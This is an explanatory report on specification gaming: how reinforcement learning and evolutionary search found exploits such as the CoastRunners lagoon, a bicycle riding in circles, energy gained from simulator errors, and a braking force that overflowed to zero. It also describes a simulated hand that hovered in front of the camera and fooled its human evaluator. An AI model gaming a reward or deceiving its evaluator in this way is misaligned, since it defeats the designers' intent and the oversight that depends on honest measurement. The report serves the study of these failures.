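# Bug exploitation in reinforcement learning and evolutionary search: what the optimizer found and what it did not gain

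## How a search for high scores works

In machine learning, bug exploitation occurs when an automated search finds a behaviour that earns a high score through a flaw or oversight in the task. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by two researchers at the AI company OpenAI, describes a famous case in which a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues gathered around 60 examples of this and closely related behaviour. This report examines what a system has besides a higher score after a successful exploit.

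What an optimizer gains from an exploit matters because exploits often appear in arguments about broader issues. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) open with the boat and with an electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A few lines later, they warn that optimizing a learned score may encourage power-seeking. Whether the boat and the circuit are evidence for that warning depends on what the optimizer gained in each case. Judging that requires knowing how the search that found the exploits works.

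### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, which uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Changing the parameters changes the agent's behaviour. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset, such as a game or ten simulated seconds of walking. Training adjusts the parameters so that the total reward per episode, called the return, tends to rise.

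Atari games are a common test bed. *Back to Basics*, by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, describes a set-up in which the policy takes as input the last four processed frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a joystick movement. The reward comes from the points in the game. The policy receives neither the rules nor any labels marking moves as right or wrong.

Methods differ in how they turn reward into adjustments. One family estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time, and corrects the estimate when the reward arrives. Another, policy gradients, has the network give each action a probability, draws actions at random according to those probabilities, and afterwards shifts the parameters by the average of

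R(a) · ∇ log p(a; θ)

where a is the sequence of actions taken, R(a) is the return it earned, θ is the list of parameters, and ∇ log p(a; θ) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes that sequence more probable. A large return therefore gives a large push towards doing the same again. Both families need some randomness, because an agent that only ever repeats its current favourite never finds out that another action pays better.

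### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also looks for high scores, but by a simpler method. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain it through the three conditions that biological evolution needs: replication, variation and selection. A computer can meet them by copying a data structure in memory, altering the copies at random, and keeping those that do well. This usually means those that score high on a fitness function, a formula that the researcher writes to express what the search should produce. For a legged robot, the formula might be the distance it covers before it falls. The search raises fitness as reinforcement learning raises reward. Some experiments have no fitness function and let programs compete for memory or processor time, but those serve mostly to study evolution itself.

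Evolutionary search can evolve the parameters of a policy as well as robots or circuits, which makes it an alternative to reinforcement learning on the same task. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, do this. In 2018 Chrabaszcz and his co-authors applied a very simple evolution strategy to Atari games, using a network of about 1.7 million parameters. One generation of their search runs as follows.

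1. Take the current parameters θ and make 798 variants, each by adding a different list of small random numbers. The noise for variant i is σε<sub>i</sub>, where σ is a fixed step size.
2. Let each variant play one episode, with a cap of 25,000 decisions, and write down the points it scored.
3. Sort the variants by score and drop all but the best 50.
4. Form the weighted mean of those 50 and make it the new θ. In symbols, θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + σ(w<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>50</sub>ε<sub>50</sub>), where the weights w add up to one and shrink with rank.

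The weights heavily favour the highest-scoring variants. Under the formula Chrabaszcz and colleagues use, the best variant counts for about 8 per cent of the mean and the fiftieth for about 0.02 per cent. The new θ then becomes the centre of the next generation. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

### Where the designer's intention comes in

The purpose of the game plays no part in these four steps. It guided the designer's choice of game and score, but the designer made both choices before the first generation. After that, the loop handles noise, points and averages. Two variants that each score 10,000, one by skilful play and one through a fault in the program, occupy neighbouring places in the sorted list and contribute almost equally to the mean. If random noise produces a variant that triggers the fault, and the fault raises its score, the next generation starts closer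 to the fault without any variant having to represent it as a fault.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) show that a search for high scores can use very little information from each episode. They ran an evolution strategy on as many as 1,440 parallel workers. The workers shared their random seeds, so each could reconstruct the noise the others had used and had to report only a single number from each episode, its return.

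Reinforcement learning usually uses more information from an episode than evolutionary search does. It can use the reward at each step and the state in which each action occurred. Salimans and colleagues also point out that policy gradients add randomness to the actions, whereas evolution strategies add it to the parameters. The extra information helps trace where the reward came from, but it doesn't show whether the designer would have approved of it. The two methods are therefore alike for the purposes of exploits, and "optimizer" can refer to either one. An optimizer is a procedure that generates candidates, scores them, and keeps or strengthens those that scored well. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" in a similarly loose way, for a search that tends towards higher-scoring policies but may not find the best one.

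Optimizers search less thoroughly than stories of exploits suggest. A search can find only behaviours that it can generate and score. A random search through 1.7 million parameters covers many behaviours that no designer considered, but it still misses many that a child would think of. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, most of the evolved players sank to the bottom, shot left and right, and died when they ran out of oxygen. This strategy scores far better than random play, and small changes to the players' parameters seldom improved on it, so the runs got stuck there.

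Evolution strategies are still in use. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) ran the same cycle of noise, scoring and recombination on language models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 variants per generation, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller models. They describe reinforcement learning as the predominant method for this kind of fine-tuning, and claim that evolution strategies are less prone to exploit the score because they raise the average score of many variants rather than the score of one. That seems plausible for an exploit that needs exact parameter values, since a little noise would spoil it. But noise would not prevent an exploit that works despite it, and Chrabaszcz's evolved players found two faults in one Atari game. The claim rests on the developers' own comparison in one task, training models to give short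 answers, and at most it concerns a difference of degree.

### Proxies, exploits and bugs

Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they score something that they can measure. Such a stand-in is a proxy. Skalse and colleagues give a small example in which everything is visible. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three equally, so the true reward is one point per room. The owner asks only for a clean attic, and the proxy pays one point for the attic and nothing for the rest. Now compare a robot that cleans the attic with a robot that cleans the other two rooms:

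| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the attic-cleaner higher, but the owner would rank it lower. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if the available policies include at least one such reversed pair. A proxy can leave something out without causing a reversal. In this house, for example, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom and ignores only the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking. In general, though, reversals are very hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy avoids reversals only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats every policy as equal.

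By that standard nearly every score is hackable, which makes the word less useful for telling a harmless imperfection from a serious one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, the true reward might be low total commuting time and the base policy typical human driving. Optimizing a proxy would then count as reward hacking if the resulting policy made total commuting time longer than it is with human drivers.

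Here, an exploit is a behaviour that scores well through a gap between what somebody scored or built and what the designer meant. "Bug" is a narrower term, meaning a fault that makes a program or device depart from its specification. The cleaning robot has no bug, because its sensors, motors and reward all work as specified. Its owner chose the wrong thing to reward. Popular accounts tend to call every exploit a bug, including several in which no software malfunctioned.

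A simulator approximates a world, most often the physics of moving bodies. An emulator reproduces a particular machine, such as an old game console, so that the machine's original programs run on a modern computer. The standard for judging a simulator is nature, while the standard for an emulator is the original machine.

### Four gaps

An exploit can use a flaw in the score itself. Krakovna and her co-authors describe a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Although the physics and the program both worked correctly, the arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face but left nothing on the blue block.

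The exploited flaw can lie in simulated physics. A simulator advances in small time steps, which introduces errors. Lehman and colleagues report evolved swimming creatures that gained speed from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts. Whether to call this a bug is partly a matter of taste, because the method of calculation was a standard approximation that worked well enough for ordinary motion, but the search produced motion outside its valid range.

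A fault can lie in a game or in the emulator that runs it. In *Q\*bert*, one of the two faults that the evolved Atari players found made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly after the first level. The same behaviour later appeared on an original Atari console, so the fault is in the game program, not the emulator. Faults of both kinds are bugs in the strict sense, or as close to it as one can get without the programmers' specification.

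The gap can also be a physical effect that the designer's model of the hardware leaves out. Adrian Thompson used evolution to wire a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. The resulting circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it performed worse when he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to it. The circuit ran on the physical chip, so no simulator error was involved. Lehman and colleagues list this experiment among valid but unexpected solutions, separately from their examples of bugs.

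Krakovna and colleagues treat the environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. They describe the trouble with simulator bugs as "a failure of abstraction", in which the designer relied on a false assumption about the world, often without noticing it. The description fits the Lego block and the chip equally well, but the repair varies from case to case. A better reward would have stopped the agent from flipping the block. It would not have fixed the problem with the swimming creatures, whose reward for speed was already reasonable.

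Cases like these are weak evidence of how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues put out a public call for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so researchers had no reason to submit a search that worked as planned.

### Score and power

Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals, through resources, options or influence; mathematical measures of it also exist. A player can gain either power or a high score without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that one switch on a pinball table sticks and adds a thousand points a second while the ball rests against it. A player who lodges the ball there can run up any score, but the display returns to zero when the game ends, and the points do not earn even one more ball. Suppose instead that the coin mechanism is faulty, and a knock on the cabinet adds fifty free games. The score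 does not change, but the player can use those games to practise, chase a record or treat friends, and could probably sell a few.

Searches that run in episodes at first seem more like the sticking switch. At the reset, the boat returns to the starting line and loses its points. The search keeps a list of parameters, adjusted to produce the same behaviour in the same setting. But a behaviour may still gain something of wider use before the reset, and a search that runs on real files or real hardware can make changes that a reset does not undo.

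## The CoastRunners boat and scores that miss the goal

The boat race is a good first case because nothing in it malfunctioned. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's post of 21 December 2016. The company was using Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and trained its agent on the score.

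The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time, just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. According to OpenAI, it still scored more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent more than human players.

OpenAI gives a figure only for the comparison with human players. People presumably miss some targets, so a perfect run of the course might come closer to the lagoon score than the 20 per cent suggests. OpenAI reports no raw scores that would settle this. It also does not state how many times it trained the agent, which learning algorithm it used, how long an episode lasted or how many people played. The agent may have found the lagoon in every training run or in only one.

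Later accounts have not filled these gaps, and the story is still based on one observation by one company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, relies on a single report, OpenAI's own post. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching text on the episode, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, a detail that does not come from OpenAI.

### Why this was not a software bug

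In OpenAI's account, CoastRunners worked as designed, so the boat did not exploit a bug in the strict sense. The game gave points for hitting targets, the targets reappeared after a while, and the lagoon was part of the map. The learning algorithm increased the return, as it was designed to do. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that scoring points and racing would go together. A game designer might still call the lagoon an oversight, since the highest-scoring strategy in a racing game was probably not meant to be one that avoids racing.

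Those who have classified the case mostly agree. The AI Incident Database files it as a failure of "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer intended, rather than "Robustness", which covers systems that operate unsafely because of their surroundings or inputs. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the boat separately from simulated robots that exploit bugs in a simulation. The database entry also carries a machine-assigned label, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That label goes well beyond the evidence, since the agent collected the points OpenAI had trained it to collect.

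### The lagoon in numbers

An invented example shows how points alone can produce the behaviour. Suppose an episode lasts 60 seconds. A boat that races reaches the finish just in time and collects 1,000 points on the way. A lap of the lagoon takes 15 seconds and passes three targets worth 100 points each, so each lap earns the boat 300 points and four laps earn it 1,200. The last column adds a 250-point bonus for crossing the finish line.

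| Behaviour over 60 seconds (invented figures) | Points | Points with a finishing bonus of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the finish | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Four laps, hitting all three targets each time | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Four laps, hitting only two targets each time | 800 | 800 |

Without the bonus, the lagoon scores 200 points more, so any bonus above 200 reverses the choice. Only the points differ between the two columns; the boat, the map and the learning algorithm are the same. The points are enough to explain the choice, whether or not a boat that never finishes keeps more options open.

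The bottom row shows why a better optimizer can make matters worse. Circling the lagoon outscores racing only if the boat times its laps well. A boat that mistimes them and misses one target in three scores less than a boat that races, so a weak search might well settle on racing and leave its designers satisfied with the score. Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. They add that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms may count such a find as a success. OpenAI's benchmark was supposed to measure performance on racing games, and for that purpose the lagoon score was misleading.

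A finishing bonus is also a less complete repair than the table suggests. Suppose the episode lasts 120 seconds or until the boat finishes, and the lagoon is beside the starting line. Eight laps of the lagoon now earn 2,400 points. Four laps followed by the race earn 2,200 plus the bonus, while racing at once earns 1,000 plus the bonus. A bonus above 200 therefore still gets the boat to finish, but only after a minute in the lagoon. Increasing the bonus doesn't change this, because the boat gets the same bonus whether or not it circles first. Most players understand the goal as finishing quickly. To make the boat race at once, the designer would also have to subtract more points per second than the 20 it earns in the lagoon.

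### Reward shaping

Krakovna and colleagues class the boat under poorly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent some rewards on the way to a goal, not only for reaching it. Without these rewards, an agent that starts by acting at random may never finish a long task, and so never receive a reward to learn from.

The idea comes from psychology. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Parr doubts that constantly adjusting rewards this way is practical with robots and algorithms. If the owner kept rewarding the dog for entering the closet, it could earn a lot of reward by walking in and out all day.

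The targets in CoastRunners resemble shaping rewards, since they reward the boat for following the route long before it finishes. Designers who shape a reward, though, normally start with a reward for the task itself, here finishing the race, and add others to guide the agent. Krakovna and her co-authors write as if someone had added the reward for hitting targets, but in OpenAI's account the points came with the game, and the post mentions no separate reward for finishing.

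### The bicycle that rode in circles

An older case fits the definition better. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned the agent a reward, while riding away from it cost nothing. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their description as quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

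The bicycle circled its starting point, although some retellings say it circled the goal. Circling the goal at a constant distance would have earned no reward for approaching, because the bicycle would never have got any nearer. A circle with a radius of 50 metres around the starting point brings the bicycle 100 metres nearer to the goal in one half of each lap and takes it 100 metres back in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is 1,000 metres away and the reward is proportional to the metres gained, with no deduction for metres lost. Ten laps then earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and further laps earn more. Circles of a suitable radius are also physically stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep earning reward without much risk of a fall.

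Parr describes another cause of the same circling. If the designer adds a reward for staying upright, and turning towards the goal risks a fall, the accumulated reward for balance can outweigh the reward for arriving. He also describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball and "vibrates", touching it continually and never trying to score. In both cases the designer meant the extra reward as a hint, but the agent receives it again each time it repeats the rewarded behaviour.

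### The potential-based rule

A year after the bicycle experiments, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to extra rewards that break their rule. They put "bugs" in quotation marks, which fits the bicycle example because the circling required no software fault.

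Write R for the original reward and F for the extra one, so that the agent trains on R + F. The rule allows any F of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, a is the action, and s′ is the state after it. The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every state, and the designer may choose it freely. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives n steps later counts γ<sup>n</sup> times as much. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

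Height on a hill is a useful picture of the potential. With γ = 1, the agent earns a reward for every metre it climbs and loses the same amount for every metre it descends. A walk that ends where it began therefore earns nothing, whatever route it takes. For a loop through three states A, B and C the sum is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero, and the same cancellation happens in a loop of any length. In the invented example, a lap of the lagoon scores 300 points even though it ends with the boat in the same place and the same three targets standing. No potential over boat positions and standing targets could produce that total. For the lap to total zero, the game would have to subtract 100 points whenever a target reappeared.

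Klassen applies the rule to a small version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point each time. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, the agent also loses 3 points for every step back, making the total loss 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

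Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever in the faulty version is worth about 51 points, so the agent does better by going to the goal for 100. With γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 points, so the agent does better by staying away from the goal. A designer who tested the reward with γ = 0.99 would see the bicycle ride to the goal, and might then raise γ to 0.999 and find that it no longer does.

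The potential preserves the best policy for a reason that goes beyond loops. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ<sup>n</sup>Φ(s<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and s<sub>n</sub> the state after n steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential stays within limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the steps go on. What remains is −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, this protects nearly optimal policies as well as the best one.

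In a race with a fixed length, the first term does not shrink to zero, so an agent could gain reward by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, gives a correction for this case, in which the designer cancels the final potential at the last step. The extra rewards then add up to an amount that again depends only on the starting state.

Ng and colleagues also show that the rule is necessary, in the sense that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Parr says that the extra reward changes the best policy in some environment, but it would do no harm in many others. For example, if the boat earned 200 points per lap of the invented lagoon instead of 300, it would earn 800 for four laps and would race, even though the points still broke the rule.

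The rule alone would not have fixed CoastRunners, because it preserves whatever goal the original reward contains. If the original reward is zero everywhere and all the extra rewards follow the rule, every policy from a given start has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer racing over circling or standing still. OpenAI would first have needed a reward for finishing. It could also have rewarded net progress along the course and penalized going backwards, without cancelling the total at the end. Circling in the lagoon would then have earned nothing, but progress would have become the goal itself rather than a hint about how to reach it.

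Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this limit. It proves that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and starting with different Q-values, which are the estimates of future reward that some algorithms learn from. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience corrects. A good guess can greatly shorten training and a bad one can lengthen it, but the guess doesn't change what counts as success.

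It is less clear how widely designers follow the rule. Parr tells his students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler extra rewards without the guarantee. The robotics account is more specific, and it is plausible because a direct reward is simple to write and often no loop earns enough reward to matter. But the designer has to know the environment well enough to be sure of that, and OpenAI turned out not to know where the targets in CoastRunners were.

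### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides taking more care with reward functions, OpenAI suggested three lines of research. It reported no test of any of them on CoastRunners.

One approach is learning from demonstrations. The agent would copy how people play, and since the vast majority try to complete the course, it would too. Imitation alone removes the need to write down a reward, along with any incentive to circle the lagoon. It also removes any incentive to find a faster line through the course than the demonstrators did, a drawback the post does not discuss.

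Another remedy is human feedback, in which people judge whole episodes or share control with the agent. OpenAI thought that a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. In the invented example, an evaluator would only have to rate finishing the race more than 200 points above spending the same time in the lagoon. But the method depends on what the evaluator can see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. They note that more feedback can correct such errors if somebody notices them.

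OpenAI's remaining suggestion is transfer learning. An agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, perhaps a reward for finishing the race. Of the three suggestions, this is the only one whose weaknesses the post describes. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high rewards to unusual inputs that don't correspond to any reasonable goal.

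## Errors in simulated physics

OpenAI's remedies for CoastRunners are all meant to improve the reward, which doesn't help when the reward is sensible but the simulated world is wrong. Researchers who want a robot or a virtual creature to move usually search in a simulator first. Lehman and colleagues note that simulated physics often runs much faster than real time, which allows more generations. But this speed depends on shortcuts. A simulator divides time into steps and relies on assumptions about what happens between them. It normally checks for collisions only at those steps, so it detects them late. It also stores each number in a limited number of bits. Each of these shortcuts has led to a well-known exploit.

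### Time steps and twitching swimmers

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks. Each creature had a small network that turned readings from its limbs into torques at its joints, and the search changed bodies and networks together. Sims first simulated the blocks' motion with the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, which treats the velocity and force at the start of each time step as constant until the step ends.

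This method produced the errors that the twitching swimmers exploited. The creatures gained what Lehman and colleagues call "free energy", which their muscles had not supplied. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a video of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

A weight on a spring shows where such energy can come from. Let x be its distance from the resting point and v its velocity. The spring accelerates it by −ω²x, where ω is the angular frequency, or 2π times the number of swings per second. Per unit of mass, the energy is

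E = ½(v² + ω²x²)

In nature, without friction, E never changes. One explicit Euler step of length h gives

x<sub>new</sub> = x + hv

v<sub>new</sub> = v − hω²x

Putting the new values into the formula for the energy gives

2E<sub>new</sub> = (v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²)

because the two terms containing xv cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the weight is in its swing. At ωh = 0.1 the energy grows by 1 per cent per step, and at ωh = 0.5 it grows by 25 per cent. With a step of a hundredth of a second, the growth depends heavily on how fast the weight swings:

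| Angular frequency ω (per second) | Time for one swing | ωh | Energy gain per step | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 s | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.63 s | 0.1 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.13 s | 0.5 | 25% | about 5 billion |

A joint limit or a program crash would stop any simulated limb before it reached the last figure, but the table shows why fast twitching helps. Slow paddling gains almost no energy from the error, so the method looks sound when tested on ordinary motion. Smaller parts also gain more energy. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k has ω = √(k/m), so a part with a quarter of the mass swings twice as fast and gains four times as much energy per step.

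Unlike a free spring, a limb in water is subject to drag, and gentle drag removes the surplus energy. But the Euler method can miscalculate stronger drag. If drag slows a part at the rate cv, one step turns v into (1 − ch)v. With ch = 2.5, the new velocity is −1.5v, so the part reverses direction and speeds up. Light parts are again the most prone to this error, because the same drag force slows them more sharply. It is unknown whether this happened in Sims's simulated water. The account by Lehman and colleagues mentions integration errors in general but gives neither his step length nor the speed of the twitching.

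Sims's finished simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within a step, estimates its error and shortens the step when necessary. In the classical version of that method, a spring at ωh = 0.5 loses about 0.02 per cent of its energy per step instead of gaining 25 per cent. Updating the velocity first and using the new velocity to update the position also repairs the spring, with much less computation. The energy then fluctuates but doesn't keep growing, provided ωh stays below 2.

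### Contacts noticed late

If a simulator checks for collisions every h seconds, a body moving at speed v travels a distance vh between checks, so it can be that far inside the floor before the simulator detects any contact. At 5 metres per second, with a check every hundredth of a second, that is up to 5 centimetres. The simulator then has to push the body out. One common method treats the contact as a stiff spring, which stores energy ½kd² at depth d, where k is the spring's stiffness. A real object loses that much kinetic energy as it presses into the surface, but a simulated one may reach the same depth without slowing at all.

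Suppose a 1-kilogram block reaches the floor at 5 metres per second, just as a step begins. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 joules. One step later, it is 5 centimetres into the floor and still moving at full speed. If the contact spring has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it now stores another 12.5 joules, so the total energy has doubled. This is the Euler error again, with ωh = 1. Halving the step would halve the depth and cut the added energy to about 3 joules.

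Sims found an error in the collision code when he evolved creatures for jumping. The error threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". After Sims fixed this error and the one in the simulated water, evolution produced many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

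The best-documented contact exploit comes from soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved bodies from several materials, hoping that softer bodies would overcome the limits of rigid blocks like Sims's. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with few cells and shorter ones for bodies with more cells, on the rough assumption that more cells made a body less stable.

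Over the generations, the robots lost cells, which lengthened the simulator's time step. Lehman and colleagues report that the bottom cells then sank into the ground between checks, and the simulator corrected the impossible position by pushing them up. The push added energy the robots had not generated, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. These robots increased the product ωh by getting smaller, which raised h, whereas Sims's swimmers had raised ω by moving faster. Tying the time step to body size might have been safe for bodies of the size the researchers had in mind, but it let the search change the accuracy of the physics.

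To patch the system, Cheney and his co-authors increased the damping on contact with the ground, which drains energy from each push, and raised the minimum size of a robot. They also changed how the system calculated the time step so that cells sank into the ground less.

Patching one error doesn't always stop the search from exploiting another. Lehman and colleagues also describe William Punch's work with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted formula for the forces between the atoms. The search found a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the formula, but the next run broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

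Modern engines also have contact faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, recounts a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, in which the hiding team forced ramps through a wall by pushing them into a corner at the right angle. Agents in the same game surfed on boxes, and robots in another game walked up walls, by exploiting other faults in their engines.

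### Numbers that do not fit

The best-known exploit of a number that grew too large comes from Robert Feldt's work on aircraft brakes. According to Lehman and colleagues, in 1997 Feldt used evolution to write control programs for a system that catches landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape that unwinds from two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. The program should stop the aircraft smoothly, without breaking the cable or hurting the pilot.

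Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, describes the requirements. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of energy. The program had to stop them within 335 metres, with no more than 360 kilonewtons in the cable or tape and no more than 2.8 times the force of gravity on the pilot. A program collected penalties for missing these targets, and a perfect program scored zero. Since energy is force times distance, any program that stops the most energetic aircraft within 335 metres must apply an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons.

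Feldt's search almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs for stopping aircraft with a cable, even heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs were braking with a force too large for the simulator to store, and it sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the simulator gave dangerously hard braking a perfect score.

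A 16-bit whole number can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more gives 0, just as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero after 99,999. However, Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, and the usual floating-point format turns an oversized number into infinity. The zero may have appeared when the simulator converted the number into a whole number, or when it divided something by infinity, but the cause is unclear from the published anecdote. The anecdote also places the brake on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's own papers place it on a runway.

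In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) calls it "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors" because it judges every program and is therefore a single point of failure. He later tested 400 evolved programs on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. Many braked light, fast aircraft too hard for the pilot, and others failed to stop the heaviest fast ones in time. Lehman and colleagues don't describe his repair, but these results suggest that the simulator now registered large forces.

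Simulators can also fail when numbers are too small. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a fault in PhysX, another widely used physics engine. PhysX uses triangles to find the distance between two shapes, and version 5.3.1 treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area. Small pieces of a basket's thin wall fell below that limit. When a simulated robot put a can in the basket, PhysX sometimes registered the can as about 2 centimetres inside a wall it wasn't touching, then removed the whole overlap in a single 4-millisecond step. This typically moved the can 21.5 millimetres, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. In one episode the can left the basket at 22 metres per second.

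This fault lowered the robot's score, whereas an exploit would have raised it. The robot had placed the can correctly, but the physics engine threw it and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, which rules out bad learning as the cause. The engine also threw the can in 16 successful episodes of the can task, since a thrown can may land back in the basket.

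A later PhysX version has a much smaller limit, and with it one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. Zhou and colleagues also tried a cruder patch, capping the speed at which the engine separates overlapping objects. The same policy's success rate on another basket task then fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent in new runs, evidently because the cap also disrupted contacts that this task needs.

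### Falling over for speed

Sims also encountered an exploit that involved no error in the physics. He scored his land creatures on their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and that some somersaulted to keep moving.

Height raised the score because a taller body moves farther when it falls. When an upright pole tips over its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its length. Over ten seconds, a 4-metre pole therefore averages 0.2 metres per second, and a pole twice as tall averages twice that. The energy was real within the simulation, since a tall upright body stores it from the start. Sims had supplied it by letting the creatures start in any stance. His patch gave each creature time to fall and settle before scoring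 began.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred jumping creatures in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the evolved creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were motionless towers. He then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose above the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times that of the earlier jumps, although it never jumped.

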